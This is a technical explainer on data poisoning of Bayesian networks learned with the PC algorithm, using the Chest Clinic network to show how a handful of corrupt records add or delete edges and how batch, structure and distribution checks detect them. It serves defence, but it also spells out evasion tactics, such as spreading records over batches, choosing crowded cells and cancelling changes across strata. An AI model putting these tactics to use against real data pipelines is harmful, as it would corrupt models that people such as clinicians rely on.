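# Detecting poisoned data when learning Bayesian networks and other graphical models

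## Graphical models, poisoned data and the checks a batch passes through

A graphical model uses a graph to describe how a set of variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node, and a missing edge between two nodes represents some kind of independence between them. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose edges point into it. Experts sometimes draw the graph from what they already know. When they can't, they use structure learning, which infers the edges and their directions from data.

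Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training data. A model that keeps learning from new records is vulnerable whenever outsiders supply some of them. If a network for diagnosing lung disease learns from the records of forty clinics, one dishonest clinic can send records that create a false edge or hide a true one, without touching the software. The natural defence is to check each batch of new records from an unverified source before merging it with the trusted data, which consist of records that have passed earlier checks.

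### The Chest Clinic network

Most work on this problem uses the Chest Clinic network, a small example that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) published in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* and that many papers call "Asia". A patient arrives with shortness of breath, which doctors call dyspnoea. The cause may be tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, more than one of these, or none of them. A recent visit to Asia raises the chance of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the chance of both lung cancer and bronchitis. Neither the X-ray nor the shortness of breath distinguishes lung cancer from tuberculosis, so the network has a node E that represents having at least one of the two.

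Each of the eight variables is either "yes" or "no". The eight edges are A → T, S → L, S → B, T → E, L → E, E → X, E → D and B → D.

| Variable | Meaning | Parents | Overall probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | recent visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| S | smoker | none | 0.5 |
| T | tuberculosis | A | 0.0104 |
| L | lung cancer | S | 0.055 |
| B | bronchitis | S | 0.45 |
| E | tuberculosis or lung cancer | T, L | 0.064828 |
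| X | abnormal chest X-ray | E | 0.110290 |
| D | dyspnoea | B, E | 0.435971 |

The conditional probabilities are these:

| Variable | Values of its parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (no parents) | 0.01 |
| S | (no parents) | 0.50 |
| T | A = yes | 0.05 |
| T | A = no | 0.01 |
| L | S = yes | 0.10 |
| L | S = no | 0.01 |
| B | S = yes | 0.60 |
| B | S = no | 0.30 |
| E | T = yes, L = yes | 1 |
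| E | T = yes, L = no | 1 |
| E | T = no, L = yes | 1 |
| E | T = no, L = no | 0 |
| X | E = yes | 0.98 |
| X | E = no | 0.05 |
| D | B = yes, E = yes | 0.90 |
| D | B = no, E = yes | 0.70 |
| D | B = yes, E = no | 0.80 |
| D | B = no, E = no | 0.10 |

These are the 1988 values as Højsgaard (2012) entered them into gRain, a program for computing with such networks, in *Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R*. The order of the entries for D is easy to misread in his code, but the table above yields exactly the probability he prints for a patient having both visited Asia and dyspnoea, 0.004501375. *Graphical Independence Networks*, Højsgaard's guide to the same program, includes the table for E and gives the overall probabilities of T, L and B. The overall probabilities of E, X and D, and the worked numbers in the rest of this section, are original calculations from these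 tables, not published results.

The probability of a complete record is a product of eight entries, one for each variable:

P(record) = P(S) · P(B | S) · P(L | S) · P(A) · P(T | A) · P(E | T, L) · P(D | B, E) · P(X | E)

The most common record has "no" for every entry, with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.290. Any record in which E contradicts T and L, such as one with T = yes and E = no, has probability zero, which rules out 128 of the 256 possible records. Even for a network this small, 18 table entries replace the 255 free numbers that an unrestricted distribution over eight yes/no variables would need.

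*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates both its attacks and its detector on records simulated from this network. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat, 2024) uses the same network. The published evidence therefore concerns one small network with some very rare values and one node whose value is fully determined by its parents. The results may not be the same on a network of fifty variables.

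### Conditional independence and how to test it

Two variables are independent when knowledge of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third when that holds within each value of the third:

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

Lung cancer and bronchitis show the difference. They occur together in 3.15% of patients, but if they were independent the share would be 0.055 × 0.45, or 2.475%. Smoking accounts for the whole excess, because the two diseases are independent among smokers and among non-smokers. The joint probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for smokers and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for non-smokers.

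Structure learning works from counts, and counts fluctuate, so it needs a statistical test. For categorical variables the usual choice is Pearson's chi-square test, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give in this form:

χ² = Σ (n_xyz − m_xyz)² / m_xyz, where m_xyz = n_xz · n_yz / n_z

Here n_xyz is the number of records with the values x, y and z, while n_xz, n_yz and n_z count the records that share the values in their subscripts. The expected count under conditional independence is m_xyz. With no conditioning variable, the sum runs over a single table of x against y.

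If independence holds, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. For two yes/no variables it has one degree of freedom for each combination of values of the conditioning variables. At the 5% significance level the test rejects independence when χ² exceeds 3.84 with one degree of freedom, or 5.99 with two. Some programs use the likelihood-ratio statistic G² = 2 Σ n_xyz ln(n_xyz / m_xyz) instead, with the same thresholds.

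In a sample of 20,000 records whose counts exactly match the network's expected values, 10 of the 200 travellers have tuberculosis, while 2.08 would be expected if travel and tuberculosis were independent. The test statistic for the edge A → T is 30.8, far above the threshold of 3.84, and the cell for those ten patients contributes 30.2 of it. In 2,000 records with the same proportions, the statistic falls to 3.1 and the test misses a real edge. A batch of 2,000 is therefore too small to learn the whole network from, which is one reason to relearn from the batch and the trusted data together.

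### The PC algorithm on three variables

Spirtes and Glymour introduced the PC algorithm in 1991, and the experiments on poisoning use it. As Averin and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge if the two variables test as independent given some set of their neighbours. It tries the empty set first, then sets of one variable, then sets of two, and so on. For each edge it removes, it stores the set that made the pair independent, which is called the separating set. After it has finished removing edges, it assigns directions to those that remain.

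Run it on smoking, lung cancer and bronchitis, again with 20,000 records at their expected counts:

1. All three pairs begin with an edge.
2. With an empty conditioning set, χ² is 779 for S and L, 1,818 for S and B, and 71 for L and B. Every value exceeds 3.84, so every edge stays.
3. With S as the conditioning variable, χ² for L and B drops to zero. The algorithm deletes the edge L – B and stores {S} as its separating set. The other two edges survive their own conditional tests, which leaves L – S – B.
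4. Because S belongs to the separating set of L and B, the two edges cannot both point into S. Three possibilities remain: L ← S → B, L → S → B and L ← S ← B.

Data cannot choose among those three graphs, since all of them imply the same single fact, that L and B are independent given S.

Tuberculosis (T) and lung cancer (L) are independent without conditioning on any other variable, so the first round of tests removes the edge between them and records an empty separating set. Both keep their edge to E. Since E is not in the separating set, the algorithm concludes that both edges point into it, giving T → E ← L. This pattern is called a v-structure: two variables with no edge between them both point to a third, called a collider. Conditioning on the collider makes the two independent variables dependent. Among patients with E = yes, everyone without cancer must have tuberculosis, while only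 1.04% of those with cancer have it.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. They have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. The Chest Clinic network has two v-structures, T → E ← L and B → D ← E. The edge between E and X must point to X, because an edge from X into E would add a v-structure. The PC algorithm applies rules of this kind in its last step. The data cannot determine the direction of A – T or which of three possible arrangements L – S – B has, so the equivalence class contains six directed graphs. Some programs choose among such open directions at random, so a reversed arrow is weak evidence of tampering unless it changes a v-structure.

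Learning a correct graph depends on correct independence tests. Averin and colleagues explain that a test that wrongly rejects independence can leave a false edge in the graph, while one that wrongly accepts it deletes a true edge and may cause errors in the directions of other edges. Sampling noise produces such errors by accident, but an attacker can produce them deliberately by adding records to the right cells of the targeted test's contingency table.

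The algorithm also assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. Node E breaks this assumption. Once T and L are known, E can take only one value, so a test of E against X given T and L cannot detect any dependence, and the algorithm can delete a true edge. bnlearn's documentation page *Asia (synthetic) data set by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* accordingly states that standard algorithms cannot recover the true structure, and that tests based on random simulation seem to do better than the usual formulas.

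Alsuwat and colleagues encountered this difficulty. From 20,000 simulated records, the PC algorithm learned a network outside the equivalence class of the original. It reversed the arrow from B to D, which removed the v-structure at D. They used this network as their reference model, the network learned from the trusted data alone. This choice is defensible because a detector needs a stable baseline more than it needs an accurate one. But an unexpected change in a later network may then be a correction that comes from new, unpoisoned data.

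Undirected models are vulnerable to the same threat. In a Gaussian graphical model, the variables follow a joint normal distribution, and an edge joins two of them unless their partial correlation r, the correlation that remains after adjusting for all the others, is zero. The standard test computes √(n − k − 3) · artanh(r), where n is the number of records and k is the number of variables adjusted for, and at the 5% level keeps the edge if the result lies outside ±1.96. Corrupt records add or remove an edge if they push the result across this boundary, much as corrupt counts do in a chi-square test. An attacker can do more with a single record here, because one extreme measurement can shift a correlation a long way, whereas a yes/no record adds only one to a cell count.

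### What the attacker knows and may do

Alsuwat and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how structure learning works and has seen the trusted data. The attacker can therefore test the attack in advance, adding records until the PC algorithm returns the desired network, and then submit only the records needed. The attacker wants the learned network to fall outside the reference model's equivalence class. Corrupt records may number at most 5% of the trusted records, or 1,000 for 20,000 trusted records.

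In one-step poisoning the attacker puts all the corrupt records in one batch, while in long-duration poisoning the attacker spreads them over several, and the 5% limit applies to their total. The long-duration experiments used 12,000 trusted records followed by four batches of 2,000 records each. The limit therefore allows 600 corrupt records in all, or 150 per batch if divided evenly. The defender relearns the network as each batch arrives.

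Two features of this threat model are open to question. First, it describes an attacker who adds records, but the experimenters removed an edge by moving records from one cell of a table to another. Changing a record in place is a stronger power than adding one, unless the attacker also supplied the original record. Second, the definition above does not count an attack as successful if it changes only probabilities. An attacker who wants the network to understate the risk to smokers can leave every edge in place and change only the probabilities in the table for L, which could mislead a doctor who relies on the network.

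A defender has two broad options, detection and robust learning. Detection, which the 2019 scheme uses, tries to find bad data and keep them out. Robust learning accepts that some bad data will get in and limits how much they can change the result. The two can be combined, but they have different weaknesses. A detector can mistakenly flag a clean record or batch, while a robust method loses some accuracy on clean data.

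### The order of the checks

Alsuwat and colleagues arrange their scheme in two layers, one that judges the batch as a whole and one that judges its records singly. The work runs in this order:

1. Learn the reference model from the trusted data, with the PC algorithm at the 5% level.
2. Add the new batch provisionally and learn the network again.
3. Compare the two networks by a distance that is zero when their edges and directions agree. If it is above zero, send the batch for offline review.
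4. If it is zero, compute for each record a conflict score, which measures how badly the record fits the reference model. Send records with a positive score, or with probability zero, for offline review.
5. Merge the remaining records with the trusted data.

Steps 2 and 3 check the network's structure to detect one-step poisoning. They adapt "reject on negative impact", a defence developed for classifiers, in which the defender trains with and without some new data and discards the data if it leads to more errors on a test set. Errors can't be counted this way for a Bayesian network learned without known answers, so the scheme counts any change of structure against the batch. The conflict score in step 4 is meant to detect long-duration poisoning, where each batch may be too weak to change the network. The scheme does not specify how to carry out the "offline review" that follows.

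The 2019 scheme lacks two checks that could be added around these layers. The first is a test of the batch's distribution, which should run before the other layers. It compares how often values and combinations of values occur in the batch and in the trusted data, and it requires no relearning. It can detect a change in the table for L that leaves every edge intact, which the structure check ignores by design.

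Tracking over time should come last because, in step 5, data that passes the checks joins the trusted data the defender uses to judge the next batch. An attacker who stays below every threshold can therefore move the baseline a little each time. The defender has a chance to notice this drift by keeping a running record of small deviations from a baseline that new batches cannot alter.

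## How few corrupt records change a learned structure

The fewer corrupt records an attack needs, the more sensitive the checks must be. Adding seven records to 20,000 can make the PC algorithm learn a false edge. Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues first measured how many records such attacks need in *Cyber Attacks Against the PC Learning Algorithm* (2018), using 10,000 records simulated from the Chest Clinic network. Alsuwat and colleagues repeated the measurements on 20,000 records for their 2019 detection scheme.

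Both experiments used the 5% significance level and the program Hugin, which learns networks with a variant of the PC algorithm. The 2018 and 2019 reference models were both outside the true network's equivalence class, so the counts show how many corrupt records it took to change one imperfect network into another. A defender with real data also has to start from a network that may be imperfect, since the true network is unknown.

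### Four ways to change the graph

To create a v-structure, the attacker takes three nodes joined in a row and adds an edge between the outer two. For example, T has edges to both A and E, so the attacker could add a false edge A → E. A and L would then both point to E with no edge between them. The 2018 paper claims that every such addition creates a new converging connection, its term for a v-structure. This is not always true under the usual definition, which requires that the two parents have no edge between them. In the chain D → B → S, adding D → S gives S two parents, B and D, that already have an edge between them. The equivalence class still changes, because the graph has a new edge.

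The attacker shields a collider by adding an edge between its two parents. Once an edge connects T and L, T → E ← L is no longer a v-structure, so the PC algorithm cannot use that pattern to point both edges at E.

The remaining two attacks target the edges that look easiest to change. One removes the weakest edge in the network, A – T, so that a visit to Asia no longer counts as a sign of tuberculosis. The other adds the "most believable" false edge, B – L, which makes bronchitis look directly relevant to lung cancer. Alzahrani and colleagues later used the same four attacks to test their own detector.

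The method for all four starts with a table of counts for the two variables. To create an edge, the attacker adds records to the cell that contributes most to the chi-square statistic. To remove one, the attacker moves records from that cell to the cell that contributes least.

This is a rule of thumb, so its counts are upper limits on how many corrupt records an attack needs. *Adversarial data poisoning attacks against the PC learning algorithm* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2020) addresses the harder problem of finding the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that make the algorithm return a chosen network. Attackers can also work entirely with true records, deleting some and copying others. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes such attacks on Bayesian inference in general.

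### Ranking edges by link strength

The 2018 paper introduces a measure called link strength to find the edges easiest to change. The measure uses Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability. An estimate based on more records has a taller, narrower distribution.

For an edge from V to W, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take one value of V and one value of W. Let n be the number of records with that value of V, and y the number among them that also have that value of W.
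2. Start from a Beta(α, β) distribution for the probability of that value of W given that value of V. The records update it to Beta(y + α, n − y + β).
3. Find the height of this distribution at its mean, (y + α) / (n + α + β).
4. Repeat for every combination of values. The link strength is the smallest height.

A low link strength shows that at least one probability in the table rests on few records, which is where an attacker can do the most with a few added records. With α = β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely at the start, and 20,000 records at their expected counts, the link strength is about 25 for A → T, 81 for S → B and 133 for S → L. The value for A → T is low because so few patients have visited Asia. These are original calculations, and the 2018 ranking also places A → T last.

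The measure also ranks edges that do not exist, on the theory that a high value makes a false edge more believable. Of five candidates (A – S, T – S, D – S, B – L and T – L), B – L ranked highest.

Link strength has a serious weakness as a guide for defenders because it measures how precisely the data determine a probability, not how strongly the two variables depend on each other. S → L scores higher than S → B, although the chi-square statistic for S and B is much larger. The ranking of false edges was also a poor guide in the 2018 experiment, where adding B – L took 13 corrupt records and adding T – L, which ranked lower, took only 8.

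Alzahrani and colleagues use a closely related measure for detection. They track how the greatest height of the Beta distribution changes as new data arrive. For q successes in K records, this height occurs at (q + α − 1) / (K + α + β − 2).

### What the attacks cost

These are the published counts from the two experiments:

| Attack | Corrupt records with 10,000 trusted records (2018) | Corrupt records with 20,000 trusted records (2019) |
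|---|---|---|
| Add D – S | 74 | 67 |
| Add S – E | 40 | 21 |
| Add A – E | 3 | 7 |
| Add B – L | 13 | 7 |
| Shield the collider E by adding T – L | 8 | 4 |
| Remove A – T | 3 changed | 3 changed |

The 2019 threat model allows 1,000 corrupt records, but the largest attack used 67 and four of the others used seven or fewer. The totals stayed the same when the attacker spread the records over several batches. A defender who looks for batches with a few per cent of bad records is looking for far more corruption than these attacks require.

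The number of corrupt records needed depends heavily on which cell the attacker chooses. In the 2018 experiment, 74 records of smokers with dyspnoea were enough to create the edge D – S. It took 272 records of non-smokers with dyspnoea, 1,120 of smokers without it, and 1,701 of non-smokers without it. The worst choice therefore required 23 times as many records as the best and would have exceeded the 5% limit.

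The same paper reports a more ambitious attack, meant to make the network show that smoking (S) causes dyspnoea (D) but not lung cancer (L). The attack changed 114 records to delete S → L, then added 74 to create an edge between S and D. Together, these 188 records equal 1.9% of the trusted data.

The figure of 114 is surprisingly low. The sample should contain about 500 smokers and 50 non-smokers with lung cancer. Relabelling 114 of those smokers as non-smokers would leave 386 smokers and 164 non-smokers, which is still an overwhelming association. The edge must have failed a test that conditions on some other variable. One such failure is enough to remove an edge, so an attacker can target whichever test is easiest to manipulate.

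In the 2018 experiments, eight corrupt records shielded the collider, but the algorithm behaved unstably when the experimenters raised the number to 17. An attacker who wants one specific change therefore has a reason to use the fewest records that work, which leaves fewer for the defender to find.

### Why seven records create the edge A – E

In the true network, a visit to Asia (A) affects "tuberculosis or lung cancer" (E) only through tuberculosis (T). A and E are marginally dependent, with a test statistic of 4.7 in 20,000 records at expected counts. The PC algorithm removes the edge between A and E when it conditions on T. To keep this false edge, an attacker must make the test of A and E given T reject independence.

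Patients with tuberculosis contribute nothing to the test, because for them E is always "yes". Everything depends on the 19,792 expected records without tuberculosis:

| Records with T = no | E = yes | E = no |
|---|---|---|
| A = yes | 10.45 | 179.55 |
| A = no | 1,078.11 | 18,523.89 |

The top-left cell is small because both values are rare. Of the 190 travellers without tuberculosis, 5.5% have lung cancer, which gives 10.45. Before the attack, χ² is zero.

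Adding six records with A = yes, E = yes and T = no raises χ² to about 3.1, still below the critical value of 3.84. With seven, the cell for these records holds 17.45 records against an expected count of 10.90. That cell contributes 3.9 to χ², which totals about 4.2, so the test rejects independence. This original calculation gives the same number of records, seven, as the 2019 experiment.

It assumes one degree of freedom, because only the patients without tuberculosis provide information. A program that also counts a degree of freedom for the patients with tuberculosis would use a threshold of 5.99, and the attacker would need nine records.

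The exact match with the published figure is partly luck. In a random sample, the count in the top-left cell typically varies by about three in either direction, so anywhere from four to ten corrupt records would be an ordinary result. For 10,000 records the same calculation gives five, while the 2018 experiment needed three. For the edge T – L, it gives five with 10,000 records, where the experiment needed eight, and seven with 20,000, where the experiment needed four. Li, Cabeli and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning with Consistent Separating Sets*, criticise the family of methods that includes PC for its lack of robustness to sampling noise. An attacker who has seen the trusted data can look for edges where noise has already moved the test result close to the threshold, because changing those edges takes fewer corrupt records.

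### The rest of the record matters

A false edge must pass the test given T and also the tests that condition on other sets of neighbours. Whether it passes these other tests depends on the other entries in the corrupt records.

If the seven records have L = yes, E = yes is consistent with the network. T and L still determine E, so χ² for A and E given T and L is zero. If the learner treats this as independence, it deletes the false edge no matter how many such records are added. If the seven records have L = no instead, E contradicts T and L. Such records have probability zero under the network, but a single one raises χ² for A and E given T and L above 100.

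The X-ray result has a similar influence. In the test given T and X, the seven records produce a statistic of only 1.6 if their X-rays are abnormal, as they are for almost all patients with E = yes, and about 169 if their X-rays are normal.

This helps a detector, because the records that do the most damage tend to fit the trusted model badly. However, the benefit depends on the software. A program that skips tests in which one variable is constant would accept the edge because of travellers with lung cancer and normal X-rays, who are rare but possible. The difficulty goes beyond this network. *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* argues that PC's output becomes unreliable whenever some variables fully determine others.

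### The square-root rule

The calculation for A and E generalises. Take n records and two yes/no variables that are independent, with probabilities p and q of "yes". The expected number of records with both is m = npq. Adding k records to that cell also raises its row and column totals, so the gap between observed and expected counts grows by slightly less than k, to about k(1 − p)(1 − q). The same gap appears in all four cells, and summing their contributions gives

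χ² ≈ k² (1 − p)(1 − q) / m

Setting this equal to 3.84 and solving for k gives the number of records needed:

k ≈ 1.96 · √(m / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For A and E among patients without tuberculosis, p is 0.0096, q is 0.055 and m is 10.45. The formula gives 6.5, which rounds up to seven.

Since m is proportional to n, k grows with the square root of the data. Four times as much data means twice as many corrupt records, but those records make up half as large a share. Recalculating the full chi-square statistic at several sizes gives this:

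| Trusted records | Corrupt records needed for A – E | Share of the trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 20,000 | 7 | 0.035% |
| 80,000 | 14 | 0.0175% |
| 320,000 | 27 | 0.0084% |

The published counts do not show this growth. Three of the five added edges needed about half as many records in the larger sample, and only A – E needed more. This is weak evidence against the rule, because each experiment used one random sample, and chance differences between samples are about as large as the increase the rule predicts from 10,000 to 20,000. A proper test would repeat each attack on many samples of each size.

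More data protect true edges much better than they protect against false ones. Real dependence produces an excess of records that grows in proportion to n, while the deviation needed to reject independence grows only with √n. The edge A – T is easiest to remove through the test given E, where χ² is 16.7 in 20,000 records at expected counts, about half its value without conditioning. Changing five records brings χ² below the threshold of 3.84. In 80,000 records, an attacker would have to change about 26, which is roughly the same share. The experimenters needed to change only three in their sample of 20,000, as would be expected if it happened to contain eight travellers with tuberculosis instead of ten.

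A defender who uses a stricter significance level makes false edges harder to create but true edges easier to delete. At the 0.1% level, the critical value is 10.83, and the attacker needs twelve records instead of seven to create A – E. However, changing two records is now enough to delete A – T.

These calculations are more useful than link strength for choosing which edges to watch. For every pair of variables in the trusted data, a defender can calculate how many corrupt records would add or remove an edge. To remove an existing edge, an attacker only needs to reverse the test closest to accepting independence. Adding a missing edge requires reversing every test that accepted independence, so the number of records depends on the test that is hardest to reverse. In the Chest Clinic network, the pairs that need the fewest records include A – T, A – E and T – L, all of which involve a value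 that only about one patient in a hundred has.

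## Testing the distribution of a batch before learning from it

The check that needs the least computation compares the counts in a batch with those in the trusted data before any relearning. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a check, in which the defender discards a batch before learning if a statistical test finds that it and the trusted data come from different distributions. This works with any learning algorithm because the test does not use one.

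Attackers who consider only the learner often choose records that are easy to detect. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied "optimal" attacks on linear classifiers, in which the attacker chooses records to do the most damage. Those records lay so far from genuine ones that an outlier filter greatly reduced their effect. Attacks that only flipped labels did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect. Corrupt yes/no records are closer to flipped labels, since each entry is an ordinary value and only the combination can be unusual.

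### Comparing the counts

Suppose there are N trusted records and M records in the batch, and sort both into the same cells, such as "smoker" and "non-smoker". Cell k holds t_k trusted records and b_k from the batch. If both sources follow the same distribution, the batch should contain about

b̂_k = M · (t_k + b_k) / (N + M)

of the records in that cell, and the trusted data should contain the rest, t̂_k. The two-sample chi-square statistic adds up the discrepancies:

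χ² = Σ [ (t_k − t̂_k)² / t̂_k + (b_k − b̂_k)² / b̂_k ]

Its degrees of freedom are the number of cells minus one. The corresponding likelihood-ratio statistic is G² = 2 Σ [ t_k ln(t_k / t̂_k) + b_k ln(b_k / b̂_k) ]. Both statistics test for dependence between a record's values and its source, not between two variables.

A defender can apply the statistic at three levels of detail. A single yes/no variable has two cells, which gives one degree of freedom and a threshold of 3.84 at the 5% level. A pair of yes/no variables has four cells, which gives three degrees of freedom and a threshold of 7.81. To test a pair within strata of a third yes/no variable, the defender computes the statistic separately for records with "yes" and records with "no" on the third variable, then adds the two results, which gives six degrees of freedom and a threshold of 12.59.

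The Chest Clinic figures below are original calculations from the network's probability tables, which are listed in *gRain demo*, a script for the gRain program. The calculations assume 20,000 trusted records and batches of 2,000, with the counts of clean records set to their expected values.

The test can detect an attack that understates the risk of smoking without removing an edge. If 50 of the 1,000 smokers in a batch have lung cancer (5%), instead of the 100 expected from the trusted data (10%), χ² in that stratum is 26.3.

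Honest batches can also differ from the trusted data. A clinic where 60% of patients smoke would produce a χ² of 73 for smoking alone. Comparing each variable among records with the same parent values distinguishes such a batch from a poisoned one, because the honest clinic's rates of lung cancer among smokers and among non-smokers would still be normal. A defender who has reason to expect a different mix of patients can therefore give less weight to changes in A and S, which have no parents, than to changes in the conditional tables.

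### Correcting for many tests

Eight variables form 28 pairs. If a defender tested each pair at the 5% level and the tests were independent, 76% of clean batches would fail at least one test. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the defender tests each pair at 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. This raises the threshold for a pair from 7.81 to 15.0, and the threshold for a test with one degree of freedom from 3.84 to 9.8.

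Holm's method, a common refinement, applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for the others. It doesn't change whether the batch fails, because one significant result is enough to fail it and the threshold for the smallest p-value stays the same.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when tests overlap, and these do because E, L and X carry much of the same information. A permutation test allows for the overlap. The defender pools the trusted records with the batch, assigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, runs all the tests and records the smallest p-value. After several thousand repetitions, the defender sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these minima fall below. Every table has to be recounted each time, but this takes little computing time for eight variables.

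Either correction limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, so a defender who receives 50 a year should expect two or three.

### Seven corrupt records in one batch

Seven records of travellers who have E = yes but no tuberculosis are enough to create the false edge A – E. Suppose the attacker adds all seven to one batch of 2,000. The last column gives the Poisson probability, the usual one for counts of rare events, that a clean batch would reach the same count by chance:

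| Records counted | Expected in a clean batch | With seven added | Probability in a clean batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes | 20 | 27 | 8% |
| E = yes | 130 | 137 | 27% |
| A = yes and E = yes | 2.0 | 9 | 1 in 3,600 |
| A = yes, E = yes and T = no | 1.0 | 8 | 1 in 71,000 |

Neither A nor E looks unusual alone, but the pair does, and its ordinary chi-square statistic of 16.5 exceeds the corrected threshold of 15.0. Stratifying by tuberculosis makes the evidence much stronger by removing the genuine travellers whose E is "yes" because of tuberculosis. A probability of 1 in 71,000 is far below the corrected significance level of 0.0018, or about 1 in 560.

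The Poisson calculation assumes the expected count is known exactly, but the defender has to estimate it from about ten trusted records. An exact test allows for this. The two sources together contain 18 such records, and the batch holds 2,000 of the 22,000 records overall, so each of the 18 has a 1 in 11 chance of being in the batch. The probability that the batch contains eight or more of them is about 1 in 11,000. This calculation is nearly the same as Fisher's exact test, but it ignores the slight effect of drawing from a finite pool. The chi-square formula applied to the same cell gives 1 in 5.6 million, which overstates the evidence by a factor of about 500. A common rule is to use exact tests whenever an expected count falls below five.

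The result also depends on how many cells the defender tests. The 56 sets of three variables have 448 cells in total, and testing them all lowers the significance threshold to about 1 in 9,000. The eight records are still significant, but only narrowly. However, 35% of clean batches contain no genuine record of this kind, and in those batches the cell would hold only the attacker's seven. The exact probability is then 1 in 2,300, which is significant if the defender chose the stratum in advance but not if they searched every cell. If the attacker spreads the seven records over four batches, with at most two in each, no single batch stands out.

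A larger attack can be harder to detect. A clean batch has about 553 smokers with dyspnoea, so adding the 67 records that created the edge D – S in the 2019 experiment gives a χ² of only 5.1 for the pair, below even the uncorrected threshold of 7.81. Stratifying by bronchitis would help if none of the 67 has it, because their cell would double from 66 to 133. If all of them have it, their cell rises only from 487 to 554, and a test of that cell gives 6.1, well below the corrected threshold of 9.8. The distribution test is strongest in cells where the trusted data have very few records, so an attacker who can add more records has a reason to put them in cells that already hold many.

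### Poisoning that leaves single variables unchanged

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, grade attacks by how much a simple detector must know about the clean data to find them:

- A level-0 attack changes the number of records.
- A level-1 attack changes the distribution of one variable.
- A level-2 attack changes the association between two variables and preserves the distribution of each.

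The first level means little for data that keep arriving, because the total is expected to grow. Its nearest equivalent is a limit on how many records each source may send.

The level-2 attack, called associative poisoning, starts with two yes/no variables. Let a be the share of records where neither is yes, b the share where only the second is yes, c the share where only the first is yes, and d the share where both are yes. The attacker chooses an amount ε and changes these shares to a + ε, b − ε, c − ε and d + ε. The share of records where the first variable is yes does not change, because (c − ε) + (d + ε) = c + d. The share for the second variable does not change either, because (b − ε) + (d + ε) = b + d.

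Their largest example uses two labels in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. They set ε to 0.29, the largest value possible, since b cannot fall below zero:

| | Male = no | Male = yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones = no | 0.26 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0 | 0.55 |
| High cheekbones = yes | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |

The poisoned values are recalculated from the rounded originals. The attack leaves both sets of totals unchanged, so any test that uses only the totals gives the same result before and after it. But the correlation between the two labels rises from −0.24 to 0.94.

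Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on image generators rather than graphical models. For each configuration, they trained ten generators on clean photographs and ten on poisoned ones. With one type of generator, the correlation between the features "high cheekbones" and "male" in the generated faces rose from −0.135 to 0.440, while the frequency of each feature did not change significantly. The attack replaced 70,170 training images, or 58% of the set. In a test on another pair of features, the effect became significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data, which is far more than attacks on the PC algorithm need.

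Mohus and colleagues consider a level-2 detector infeasible in practice, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features and an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. Both objections are weak for a Bayesian network, because its variables are fixed in advance and the PC algorithm counts every pair in its first round anyway. They also doubt that defenders will have data guaranteed to be clean, which is a more serious objection. For defenders without such data, they suggest flagging the pairs with the most extreme associations, but they concede that genuine associations may be stronger than malicious ones. In the Chest Clinic network, that method would flag the genuine link between E and the X-ray.

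With trusted counts available, disguising the attack on A – E makes it easier to detect. To keep both totals fixed, the attacker changes E from "no" to "yes" for seven travellers and from "yes" to "no" for seven other patients:

| Records in the batch | E = yes | E = no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes | 2 → 9 | 18 → 11 | 20 |
| A = no | 128 → 121 | 1,852 → 1,859 | 1,980 |
| Total | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

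The statistic for each single variable is now exactly zero, but the statistic for the pair rises from 16.5 to 19.6 because the attacker has removed travellers from one cell as well as adding them to another.

Mohus and colleagues show that an attacker can also apply the construction separately within each stratum of other variables, and that the change in a pair's table is the sum of the changes in the strata. If those changes cancel, the pair's table stays the same. For instance, an attacker could strengthen the association between lung cancer and bronchitis by seven records among non-smokers and weaken it by seven among smokers. The counts for smoking, lung cancer and bronchitis, both individually and in pairs, would not change. Within the strata, χ² is 19.5 for non-smokers and 2.1 for smokers, a total of 21.5 with six degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.0015, just below the corrected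 significance level for 28 tests. The merged data would still give no edge between lung cancer and bronchitis, so the test would flag the batch before the structure changes.

### Choosing strata as the network grows

Testing all 28 pairs of variables within both values of each of the six remaining variables takes 336 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.00015. The test among non-smokers in the last example, with a p-value of 0.0002, would no longer count as evidence. A defender who chooses strata in advance can run fewer tests and keep a higher threshold.

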